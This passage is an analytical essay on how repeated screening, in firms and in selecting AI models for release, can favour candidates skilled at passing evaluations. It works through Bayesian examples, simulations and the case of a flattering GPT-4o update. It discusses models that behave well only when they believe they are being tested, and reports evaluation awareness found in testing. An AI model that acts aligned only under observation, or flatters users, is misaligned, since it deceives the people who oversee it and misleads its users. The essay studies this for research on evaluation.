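# Does repeated screening favour skilled impression managers? Promotion tournaments, Goodhart effects and the selection of AI models

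## The claim about repeated screening, and the terms it uses

Repeated screening means putting a pool of candidates through a series of evaluations and dropping some at each one. Firms do this when they promote managers level by level, and AI companies do something similar when they test several versions of a model and release only one. Another round can catch what earlier rounds missed, but any evaluation reflects both the quality the evaluators want and the candidate's skill at being evaluated. After enough rounds, a growing share of the survivors may be candidates whose main skill is passing evaluations.

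Suppose a firm has six levels of management, and the people who decide each promotion see the candidates mostly in meetings. They seldom see how a manager treats subordinates, who did the work he presents, or whether his projects have held up two years later. Suppose also that one junior manager in ten is unusually good in meetings but no better than the others at managing. These managers win the first promotion somewhat more often than their colleagues, so they make up a larger share of the candidates for the second. The judges for that promotion also see candidates mostly in meetings, and also favour them. By the sixth level they could be a large part of the leadership, although nobody set out to promote them and each decision looked reasonable on the evidence the judges had.

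A candidate here means a person or an AI model that someone may accept or reject. A screen is an evaluation that decides which candidates go on, and a stage is one screen in a series. Enrichment is a rise in the share of one type of candidate among those who survive a screen, which can happen without any candidate changing. Evaluation-passing skill is anything that raises a candidate's chance of passing without raising the quality the evaluators are looking for. In people, much of this skill is impression management, which means shaping one's behaviour to control the impression an evaluator forms, whether or not that impression is accurate. A candidate is sincere if the same dispositions govern its behaviour during evaluation and the rest of the time.

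People tend to confuse a modest form of the claim with an ambitious one. The modest form is only that the share of skilled impression managers rises from stage to stage. The ambitious form adds that the survivors are worse at the job than the people the firm would have got with fewer rounds, or by drawing lots. This does not follow from the modest form. Meetings reveal some real knowledge and judgement, so the people at the top could easily be better than those not promoted at both managing impressions and doing the job.

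The claim can also be applied to AI models. A developer trains several versions of a model, tests and compares them, releases one, withholds the rest, and repeats the process some months later. If the claim held here, models that behave well mainly when they are being tested would make up a growing share of those released. A long record of passed tests would be weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly measures skill at tests. More tests of the same sort would not fix this and could make it worse. Developers would also struggle to notice the problem, since the candidates they most needed to catch would have some of the cleanest results.

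Some AI safety researchers already hold a version of this view. In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed what they call a behavioural selection model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises it as the claim that optimisation favours whatever passes the selection criteria, including models that are aligned (behave as their developers intend) only while someone monitors them.

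Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this idea. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how well it does on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models with better test results leave more copies in the next generation. When the two scores were unrelated, about a quarter of the beliefs at the start did well on the test while doing harm, and after selection the share averaged about 35%. Eicher also reports a larger rise, from 0.1 to about 0.32, in a population that includes a distinct cluster of deceptive beliefs. This result is harder to interpret because the 0.1 includes only beliefs from that cluster, while the 0.32 includes beliefs from any cluster that do well on the test and do harm. The simulation involved no real models, so it shows that the mechanism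 is possible but not whether it operates in practice.

### Where the idea comes from

The suspicion that selection favours the wrong people is much older than AI. In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that decent people could not run a totalitarian state. Such a state needs people to do cruel work in its secret police, camps and propaganda ministry, and it fills its highest posts from those who do that work, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power." People with scruples hold back, and the posts offer little to attract them anyway. Hayek borrowed a comparison from the economist Frank Knight, who thought a ruler who dislikes power was about as likely in such a system as a tender-hearted whipping-master on a slave plantation.

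Hayek's mechanism differs from the one in the six-level firm because it involves no deception. The dictator wants ruthless subordinates and gets them, whereas the firm wants good managers and gets good talkers. In both cases, the filter determines what sort of person ends up on top without changing any individual. Lord Acton's line about power corrupting, the epigraph to Hayek's chapter, is a claim about how holding office changes a person. One could believe either this or the claim about selection without believing the other.

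The popular modern version of the claim concerns psychopaths in business. Psychopathy is a syndrome that combines charm, grandiosity and lying with a lack of remorse and poor self-control, and the psychologist Robert Hare devised the standard checklist for measuring it. In 2002, he told a questioner at a police conference: "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The questioner was a journalist, and the international press reported the remark within days. Hare and the organisational psychologist Paul Babiak then wrote a book on the subject, *Snakes in Suits* (2006). *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) later found that among 203 managers and other professionals, those who scored higher on the checklist tended to be rated better for communication and strategic thinking, but worse for teamwork and performance.

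That looks very much like the six-level firm. Yet the scores had almost no relation to a person's rank in the company, which counts against the view that promotion concentrates such people at the top. *Why Office Jerks Get Ahead*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which narcissism went with higher salaries, Machiavellianism (a bent for calculated manipulation) with leadership positions, and psychopathy with worse careers. If promotion does favour some unpleasant type of person, that type may not be the psychopath.

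### Base rates, spread and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of a pool that belongs to a given type before any screening. About 15% of male offenders reach 30 out of 40 on Hare's checklist, the usual research threshold for psychopathy, compared with about 4% of the people whom Babiak and colleagues studied. Using the same screen on those two populations would therefore be a very different task in each.

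The selection ratio is the number of places divided by the number of candidates. Five posts and a hundred applicants give a ratio of 0.05. When the ratio is close to 1, nearly everyone gets in and the evaluation hardly matters. Ratios multiply across stages, so a firm that promotes one person in five at each of six levels ends up with one in 15,625 of those who started. Any trait the screens favour, even slightly, can build up over the stages.

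The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical member of a group lies from the group's average. Male offenders average about 22 on the checklist, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the threshold of 30 is about one standard deviation above their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people score higher than that, close to the 15% given above.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no tendency to rise or fall together. Among the managers, checklist scores had a correlation of −0.71 with ratings as a team player and 0.02 with rank. Psychologists call the correlation between candidates' scores on a screen and their later job performance the screen's predictive validity.

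Bayes' rule shows how the mix of candidates changes when some of them pass. It is easiest in terms of odds, meaning the number of one type set against the number of the other:

odds after the screen = odds before the screen × (pass rate of one type ÷ pass rate of the other)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the firm, the odds of good talkers to everyone else start at 10:90. If 60% of the talkers and 20% of the others win the first promotion, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the new odds are 30:90. Talkers were 10% of the candidates and are now 25% of those promoted. The new odds become the starting odds for the next stage. If both types pass at the same rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the expected mix stays the same, however harsh the screen.

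### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers arrive at the weights in stages rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no particular way of behaving.

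Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained further on chosen examples, such as model answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which receive scores, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

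OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A candidate version first faced sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts talked to it and judged whether it felt right. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, checked mainly for harms that a malicious user might cause. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with those of other users.

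Outside bodies sometimes test candidates too. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 for any tendency to sabotage safety research. It found initial evidence against such a tendency, and it also found that the model could distinguish these tests from real use when prompted to do so. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness", and it is something like the manager's sense of who is in the room.

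OpenAI wrote its account because an update to its model GPT-4o, released in April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had done well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers had said that something felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for flattery and released the update on the strength of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

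So a candidate model that was good at pleasing its judges passed a series of screens. But this is a weak example of enrichment, because the model did not come from a large pool. OpenAI suspects that the flattery came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests.

### Selecting a candidate and modifying one

Selection means choosing among candidates without changing them, while modification means changing a candidate so that it does better. Promotion is selection and coaching is modification. For language models, reinforcement learning is modification, and deciding whether to release a model is selection.

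*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on tests for AI misalignment, illustrates the difference with two philanthropists. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French, and each uses the ability to translate "I want a million pounds" as the test. Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by until one of them can do it. She will probably find a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster that announces the test and the prize, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation with ChatGPT, so Bob might as well have picked someone at random. Both used the same test, but Bob gave people a reason and an opportunity to find the answer without knowing French.

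The essay also gives a numerical version for AI, which assumes that 90% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer tries one idea after another, discarding each model that fails the test, until one passes. By Bayes' rule the odds of aligned to misaligned go from 10:90 to 900:900, so the model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, and passing is easy to learn without becoming aligned, the chance probably stays near 10%. The author presents the 50% as a mathematical consequence of the assumptions and the 10% as a judgement about how training would go.

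In this example, selection raises the developer's chance of getting an aligned model from one in ten to one in two. The same arithmetic explains how the firm filled with talkers. Whether selection helps or hurts depends on which type passes more often. The size of the gain depends on the test and on the base rate. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, the chance rises only to about 2%. Even in the favourable case, half of the surviving models are misaligned.

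Real development mixes the two operations. A developer who sees one version's test results uses them to decide what to try next, so the results influence training even when nobody trains on the test directly. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, which makes a strict division between training signals and held-back tests artificial. GPT-4o's flattering update is an example of this mixing. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards, and it used the same kind of clicks as one of its measures in the A/B test, the last screen before release. On that measure, the test checked whether the model had learned what OpenAI had just trained it to do.

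## Sincerity, impression management and skill at passing tests

The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased users during OpenAI's A/B test and kept flattering them after its release. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it treated the two groups differently. Its skill at pleasing users helped it pass, and it was still sincere. Other candidates perform for their evaluators and fail anyway. Sincerity, impression management and skill at passing evaluations are separate things, and anyone arguing about what screening selects for has to specify which they mean.

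### What each term requires

*Impression management in distributive justice* cites research finding that people help others more, conform more and punish uncooperative people more when someone is watching. Sincerity therefore cannot mean behaving identically with and without an audience, or hardly anyone would be sincere. Defining it by dispositions instead of behaviour raises a different problem, because "behave well whenever someone is watching" is itself a disposition, and a candidate who has it still has it when no one is watching.

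A thought experiment deals with both problems. The task and surroundings stay the same, and only the candidate's belief about whether anyone is evaluating it changes. The candidate is sincere if its conduct then stays the same in the respects the evaluators care about. Wearing a better jacket to a promotion interview doesn't make a manager insincere, but being patient with subordinates only while his own boss is in the room does. Sincerity in this sense differs from honesty, since a man who always lies to everybody counts as sincere if he does so whether or not anyone is evaluating him.

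In *Impression Management*, Leary and Kowalski (1990) separate people's wish to control others' impressions of them from the work of creating those impressions, because people sometimes care a great deal about how they look but do nothing about it. Much of this work is habitual. For example, employees may tuck in their shirts and smile as they enter the boss's office without noticing.

The psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman (1982) sorted impression management tactics by the impression a person is trying to give. People use ingratiation to seem likeable, self-promotion to seem competent, exemplification to seem upright, intimidation to seem powerful and supplication to seem helpless. A person can often use several of these honestly because, according to EBSCO's article on self-presentation, most people have enough interests and talents to support many different impressions.

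In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) distinguished honest from deceptive impression management. A candidate who explains her qualifications clearly is managing an impression honestly. They defined faking as the deceptive kind, a conscious distortion of answers to get a better score or make a better impression. Faking can be done by omission, as when a candidate who left his last job because of burnout, a quarrel with his supervisor and a lack of prospects mentions only the lack of prospects. They collected 125 faking behaviours from earlier research, popular books on interviews and conversations with 35 job candidates, then built a questionnaire that ranges from exaggerating past responsibilities to claiming skills one does not have. Over 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they surveyed admitted to some faking, though far fewer admitted to the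 kinds closest to lying. Insincerity in interviews is therefore mostly a matter of degree, and classing some candidates as insincere requires choosing a cutoff.

Whether a trait counts as skill at passing tests or as quality depends on what the screen is meant to select for. Charm helps an accountant get hired without improving the accounts, but it is part of a salesman's job.

Wanting to impress is different from being able to. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides question the usual assumption that most people are good at presenting themselves. *Essays on faking in the employment interview*, a dissertation, treats faking as a function of the capacity, willingness and opportunity to fake. Capacity is close to evaluation-passing skill and willingness is close to insincerity, and a candidate may have plenty of one and none of the other.

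### Six hard cases

| Candidate | Sincere? | Manages impressions? | Evaluation-passing skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming and honest | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the job needs charm |
| Honest, interviews badly | Yes | Little, or badly | Low |
| Believes a false picture of himself | Yes | Without deceiving on purpose | Yes |
| Passes by luck | Either | Either | None needed |
| AI model that recognises a test and behaves the same | Yes | No | None from recognising it |
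| AI model that behaves well only because it cannot tell tests from real use | No | Yes | None yet |

A candidate can be both charming and honest, so skill at passing tests does not prove bad character. Researchers have had trouble distinguishing such people from fakers, and *I (might be) just that good* describes a questionnaire that psychologists developed to measure honest impression management. For a firm that wants good managers, though, charm causes the same problem whether or not it is honest, because it wins promotions without improving management.

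When a candidate wins a place through charm, someone else loses it, and an honest candidate who interviews badly may lose it because he describes himself accurately. *To Whom Is the Self Presented?* (Greenwald and Breckler, 1985) describes a study that compared people's ratings of themselves with observers' ratings of them. Most people rated themselves more favourably than the observers did, but depressed people rated themselves about as the observers did. An interviewer who takes self-descriptions at face value will mark down the people whose descriptions are correct.

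Most of those flattering self-descriptions are probably not lies. Greenwald and Breckler collected several kinds of evidence that people believe them. In one experiment, psychologists told college students at random that they had done well or badly on a supposed test of social intelligence, then attached them to a machine described as a lie detector. The students still credited success to themselves and blamed failure on circumstances. People also make favourable judgements about themselves faster than unfavourable ones, whereas inventing an answer should take extra time. In another study, people flattered themselves in private but were modest in public, the reverse of what we would expect if they were trying to impress others. These were mostly laboratory studies with no job at stake, so they do not rule out deliberate faking being common in job interviews.

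The self-deceived candidate is sincere, since he would give the same account of himself in his diary. Levashina and Campion leave him out of their definition of faking because he does not distort anything on purpose. Lie detectors and warnings about honesty do little against a man who believes what he is saying, and his belief may make him more convincing.

A weak applicant can pass an interview by luck if the interviewer happens to ask about the one project he knows well, but his chance of passing the next interview is no better than before. Skill at passing evaluations, unlike luck, carries over to the next stage, so only skill can build up over a series of screens. Evaluators cannot tell from a single result whether a candidate passed through this skill or through luck.

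UK AISI found some evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, but that does not by itself make the model insincere. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case its test results are a fair sample of its conduct. Evaluators can no longer be sure of this, though, because an insincere model with the same awareness could produce the same results.

Suppose a model would misbehave if it were confident that nobody was testing it, but it can never be confident of this. It behaves well both in tests and in use, so its record is accurate for now, and it has no advantage over an equally well-behaved model that is sincere. By the thought experiment above, it is still insincere, because it would behave differently if its view of the situation changed. Its good behaviour depends on not knowing whether it is being tested, so a detail that appears only in real users'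 messages could end it. Ordinary test records will not distinguish this model from the sincere one, but evaluators might do so by giving both models convincing evidence that nobody is testing them and seeing which one changes its behaviour.

### Selection without intention

People can rise through repeated screening without scheming or even noticing what is happening. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) illustrates this with a simulation of 100 laboratories that compete to publish and never cheat.

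Each laboratory has a level of power, meaning the probability that it detects a true hypothesis when it tests one, and a level of effort, meaning the care it takes over its methods. Care takes time. In every round a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

where e is its effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort also determines the false-positive rate α, which is the probability that a study supports a hypothesis that is in fact false:

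α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

where W is power. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Suppose two laboratories both have a power of 0.8. The careful one has an effort of 75, so it starts a study in about 63% of rounds and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The careless one has an effort of 15, so it starts a study in about 77% of rounds and has a false-positive rate of 20%. If both test only new hypotheses, the formulas give the careful laboratory about 8 publications in 100 rounds, of which about 36% are false, and the careless one about 20, of which about 69% are false.

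After each round of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The laboratory with the most accumulated credit for its publications among another random ten then founds a new one, which copies its parent's methods with occasional small random changes. They ran the simulation for a million rounds, 50 times for each setting. When they held power constant and let effort vary, effort fell. This happened because careless laboratories published more and so had more descendants, without any laboratory deciding to be careless. At the lowest possible effort the false-positive rate is 67%, and at that rate about 88% of newly published findings would be false.

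Checking results slowed the decline in effort but did not prevent it. Smaldino and McElreath added replication, in which laboratories repeat each other's published studies, and penalised the original laboratory for a failed replication by 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless laboratories avoided a failed replication, and the highest scorers came from among them. The average hardly mattered, because only the top laboratory in each group of ten founded a new one.

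In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description before looking at the original code, and found an error in the original. After they corrected it, the share of studies that were replications rose to nearly 100% for a while before falling back, which had not happened in the 2016 version. Effort still collapsed, and the false-positive rate again reached 67%.

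The evidence that real science works like this is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of complaints. That fits the model, but it would also fit if scientists knowingly cut corners to get ahead, and Smaldino and McElreath accept that reality is probably a mixture. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, doubts that the two can be separated, since anyone who sticks with methods known to produce errors has implicitly accepted a higher chance of misleading people. He may be right about the blame, but the selection depends on how much a laboratory publishes, whatever its motives.

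According to Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, the process needs a bottleneck in hiring and promotion, a measure of success that people can exploit, and successful scientists who pass on their methods. The six-level firm meets the first two conditions but not the third. In the simulation, new laboratories inherit their methods with random changes, which keep producing laboratories more careless than any that existed at the start. A firm that only promotes from within can fill its top level with the best talkers it hired, but it has no way to produce better talkers than those.

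### Three claims that people confuse

People who worry that repeated screening favours the insincere may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that insincere candidates become a larger share of the survivors. This happens only if insincere candidates pass more often than sincere ones, and many screens have the opposite effect. A firm that phones every former employer will reject a larger share of the applicants who invented their experience than of those who did not, so fewer of the remaining applicants will have invented theirs, as a proportion. A rise in the share of good talkers does not establish the claim either, because a good talker may be sincere.

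The claim that repeated screening favours skilled impression managers may mean that the insincere candidates who survive are more skilled than those who were caught. This can be true while the insincere share of candidates shrinks. If a firm telephones to check what applicants wrote, those who invented credentials and still pass are the ones who arranged for a friend to answer. After several rounds there may be very few of them left, and those few will be hard to catch by telephone. The claim can also be false while the insincere share grows. If an employer believes whatever applicants write, those who invent credentials will gain on honest applicants, but clumsy inventors will do as well as clever ones.

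Or they may mean that passing stops being evidence of quality. That depends on whether good candidates pass more often than bad ones, not on whether sincere candidates pass more often than insincere ones. A firm could fill up with flatterers and still learn something from its interviews if the flatterers who know the work do better in them than those who don't. An employer who hired accountants for their handwriting would learn almost nothing about their accounting, even if every applicant were sincere. Evidence usually weakens long before it disappears. In the laboratory simulation, a positive result was at first 16 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one, and at the lowest effort it was still 1.2 times as likely.

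## How repeated screening changes the mix of candidates

In a series of screens, Bayes' rule applies again at every stage. If type A passes every stage at one rate and type B at another, and nothing but type affects a candidate's chances, then after n stages:

odds of A to B = starting odds × (pass rate of A ÷ pass rate of B)ⁿ

In the six-level firm, 60% of the good talkers and 20% of the others won the first promotion, a ratio of 3. If the ratio stayed at 3 for all six promotions, the starting odds of 10:90 would be multiplied by 3⁶, or 729. The odds at the top would then be 81:1, so about 99% of the top managers would be good talkers. When pass rates differ between stages, each stage has its own ratio and the overall ratio is their product, as in the formula for medical tests in *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020).

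When one group is much more likely than another to pass a test, repeated testing changes the mix quickly. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) gives the example of Alicia, who is tested for a disease that affects one in 1,000 women her age. The test is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, so a sick person is 19 times as likely as a healthy one to test positive. Because the disease is rare, Alicia's first positive result raises her chance of having it to only 1.9%. A second raises it to about 27%.

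Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, solved the rule for the number of positive tests a doctor needs to reach a given level of confidence. In terms of candidates, with ln for the natural logarithm:

number of stages = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(ratio of pass rates)

Alicia's doctor would need four positive results in a row to be 95% sure. Under the formula, rarity only delays a type with an advantage. If such a type starts out ten times rarer, the number of extra stages it needs to catch up depends only on the ratio of the two types' pass rates.

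With three or more types, the rule applies to each pair. The type with the highest pass rate therefore gains on all the others at every stage and eventually makes up nearly all of any survivors, whatever the screen was meant to find. A type that passes 80% of the time will eventually disappear if its rivals pass 95% of the time. Balayla writes that a type's share approaches 100% whenever more than half of its members pass each time. This is true when there are two types and their pass rates add up to 1, as they do for Alicia's test, but not in general.

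### A worked example with three types

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 900 are sincere and pass each stage with probability 0.80. Another 90 are insincere and bad at hiding it, and pass with probability 0.30. The last 10 are insincere but good at hiding it, and pass with probability 0.95. The table gives the expected number of each type remaining, so some entries are fractions.

| Stages passed | Sincere | Insincere, unskilled | Insincere, skilled | Insincere share of survivors | Skilled share of the insincere |
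|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 720 | 27 | 9.5 | 4.8% | 26% |
| 3 | 460.8 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 2.3% | 78% |
| 5 | 294.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 2.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 96.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.8% | over 99% |
| 14 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 11.0% | over 99% |
| 20 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 25.7% | over 99% |

The first screen halves the share of insincere candidates, and the first three together cut it by more than three quarters, almost entirely by removing clumsy insincere candidates. Hardly any of those remain after the third stage, and each further stage mostly rejects sincere people. The insincere share starts to rise at the fourth stage and passes its original 10% at the fourteenth. If the firm kept screening, skilled insincere candidates would outnumber sincere ones at the twenty-seventh stage, with about five candidates left.

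Another stage of screening lowers the insincere share only if the remaining insincere candidates pass less often, on average, than the sincere ones. The average pass rate of the insincere starts at 37% and rises to 47% after one stage and 64% after two, as the less skilled drop out. Each candidate's chance of passing stays the same, but after three stages the insincere group consists mostly of its most skilled members. The group's average pass rate is then 81%, just above the 80% of the sincere, so the fourth stage is the first to raise the insincere share.

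After five stages, far fewer insincere candidates remain, and 97% of them are skilled. Picking a survivor at random would be safer than picking at random from the original pool, but another screen of the same kind would be much less likely to catch an insincere candidate than the first one was.

These results depend on the 0.95 pass rate for skilled insincere candidates. The next table shows the insincere share at different values of that rate, with everything else unchanged.

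| Stages passed | Skilled insincere pass at 0.95 | At 0.80, like the sincere | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 25.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If skilled insincere candidates pass exactly as often as sincere ones, the insincere share falls to 1.1% and stays there, because the screens remove clumsy insincere candidates but cannot separate the other two types. If they pass less often than sincere candidates, every stage lowers the insincere share. Repeated screening therefore backfires only if skilled insincere candidates look better than sincere ones, which is possible if they say what evaluators want to hear while sincere candidates admit their weaknesses.

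Even then, the advantage must be big enough to matter before the candidates run out. If skilled insincere candidates passed each stage at a rate of 0.85, the insincere share would not return to 10% until the thirty-eighth stage, when about one candidate in 5,000 would be left. If only one of the 100 insincere candidates were skilled, with the main example's pass rate of 0.95, it would take 27 stages. Few people go through that many promotions. In a firm with six promotion stages, the main example predicts an insincere share of 3% at the top, compared with 10% among the people hired.

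The same institution can also reward different types under different rules. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless laboratories published more and took over. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, modelled laboratories that can use theory to choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be correct than the other. These laboratories still competed under pressure to publish, but careful work now helped them succeed. High effort evolved, and false positives fell to a technical minimum, even without replication.

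### A screen that enriches the wrong candidates

Biologists can watch repeated screening change a mix of candidates in phage display, a method for finding peptides (short protein fragments) that bind to a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. These peptides can become drugs. Biologists start with about a billion viruses that infect bacteria, each carrying a different peptide on its surface. They expose the viruses to the target, wash away those that do not stick, and let the rest multiply in bacteria. They usually repeat this for several rounds.

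In phage display, a virus can become more common by binding to the target or by multiplying quickly, so the rule for odds applies with the pass rate multiplied by the number of copies each survivor makes. Matochko, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective identification of parasitic sequences in phage display screens*, let a library of a billion viruses multiply with no target, after which six peptides made up about 8% of it. They identified 770 fast-growing sequences, which they called parasites, and found 197 of them in published screens that used the same library. Many of the published peptides do bind their targets, so fast growth does not prove that a result is false, but the screens probably missed slow-growing viruses whose peptides bind just as well.

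Some of the viruses that survive screening have no peptide to test. A manufacturing fault leaves a few of these in every library, and they multiply faster because a peptide gets in the way of infecting bacteria. Bakhshinejad and Kjaer (2025), in *On the origin of non-specific binders*, report that the share of these empty viruses rose with each round of growth and jumped most in the third and last, though useful enrichment was already visible after the first round of binding. *High-throughput sequencing enhanced phage display enables the identification of patient-specific epitope motifs* describes another experiment, in which a few peptides dominated each sample by the third round. Many of these also appeared in the control samples, so something other than the target made them succeed.

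Bakhshinejad and Kjaer recommend running several separate selections with one round of growth each and keeping the peptides that turn up in all of them. This works for viruses because it cuts out the growth that favours parasites. In the three-type model, splitting up the tests this way would change nothing for candidates who only pass or fail, because five independent tests on one day leave the same survivors as five tests over five years. The biologists also grow the library for the same number of rounds without the target and discard whatever thrives there too. This precaution has no obvious counterpart in hiring, since a firm would have to run its promotions without selecting for management ability and see who still got promoted.

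### Pass rates that vary

The three-type model gives every sincere candidate the same chance of passing. Real candidates differ, which can reverse the result. Suppose half of the 900 sincere candidates pass each stage with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, which still averages 0.80. The first stage gives the same result as before. After twenty stages, however, the insincere share is 2.2% instead of 25.7%, because 161 of the sincere candidates who interview well remain, compared with fewer than four insincere ones. The share never gets back to 10%. The long-run mix depends on how the pass rate of skilled insincere candidates compares with that of the best sincere candidates, and the sincere average hardly matters.

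Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, point out that the highest-risk members of a mixed population tend to die or drop out first, so the death rate of the whole group can follow a different course from that of any of its parts. The same happens with pass rates. In the main example, 76% of candidates pass the first stage and 83% of those who reach the twentieth pass it, although no candidate has improved. A firm that saw this rise might mistakenly conclude that its training was working.

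Pass rates also depend on how hard the screen is. Suppose scores at each stage follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, and the pass mark initially gives the rates in the main example. If the firm raises the mark until only 20% of sincere candidates pass, about 48% of the skilled insincere candidates still pass. The ratio of the two pass rates rises from 1.19 to 2.4, and the insincere share exceeds its original level at the third stage instead of the fourteenth. Only about eight of the 1,000 candidates are left after the third stage. A firm that promotes one manager in five at each level is closer to this case than to the main example.

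In a contest for a fixed number of places, the pass mark depends on who else is competing. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* shows that one microbial strain's advantage over another stays constant when crowding does not affect selection and the strains do not affect each other. Promotion contests break the second condition, because the mark needed for the same number of places rises as skilled impression managers fill the pool. Under the bell-curve assumption, their advantage over sincere candidates rises with it. A constant advantage would appear as a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the odds, and *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* used this method to measure selection between two strains of an insect bacterium. An employer could draw such a graph only if it knew which candidates were insincere.

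The model also treats the stages as independent, so among candidates of one type, passing one stage does not make passing the next more likely. Balayla warns that the same test, repeated soon afterwards under the same conditions and perhaps read by the same person, may not be an independent observation. If the second stage exactly reproduced the first, everyone who passed the first would pass again, and the insincere share would stay at 4.8% however many times the firm repeated it. Stages that share only some errors would give results between this case and the main table. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes statistical models for such sequences, including those where only people who pass one test go on to the next, but the models require data on how the results depend on each other.

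### New entrants

Most firms hire from outside as well as promoting from within. Suppose that after each stage the firm tops the pool up to 1,000 with newcomers in the original proportions, nine sincere to one insincere. The insincere share of the pool falls from 10% to about 4.5%, then climbs slowly and settles at 6.8%. The newcomers include clumsy insincere candidates for the next stage to remove, and sincere ones to replace those rejected by mistake.

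This does not help at the top if the top posts go to whoever has lasted longest. Among candidates who have passed fourteen stages, 11% are insincere, as in the main table, whatever happens to the people who joined later. The source of the newcomers also matters. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, new laboratories resemble their parents, which are the winners, and this speeds up the change. The same may happen in a firm whose successful managers choose recruits like themselves. Replacing a rejected candidate with a fresh draw until somebody passes is a different process, because the number of draws then matters as well as the number of stages.

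### When candidates learn from each stage

People who take tests repeatedly get better at them, whereas the analysis so far has treated candidates as unchanged by screening. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test questions, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites an analysis of many studies in which scores on ability tests rose until about the third attempt and then levelled off.

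Learning does less harm than one might expect if everybody learns equally. Suppose all three types gain a quarter of a standard deviation at the second stage, another quarter at the third, and nothing after that. On the bell curves above, the sincere go from passing 80% of the time to 91%, while the skilled insincere go from 95% to only 98% because they had little room to improve. This shrinks the advantage of the skilled insincere, and the insincere share doesn't pass 10% until the twenty-eighth stage.

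The trouble comes when the insincere learn more. Suppose sincere candidates do not change, but after each stage half of the unskilled insincere survivors work out how to pass and become skilled. The insincere share then goes like this:

| Stages passed | Nobody learns | Half of the surviving unskilled insincere learn at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 6.6% |
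| 8 | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 14.3% |
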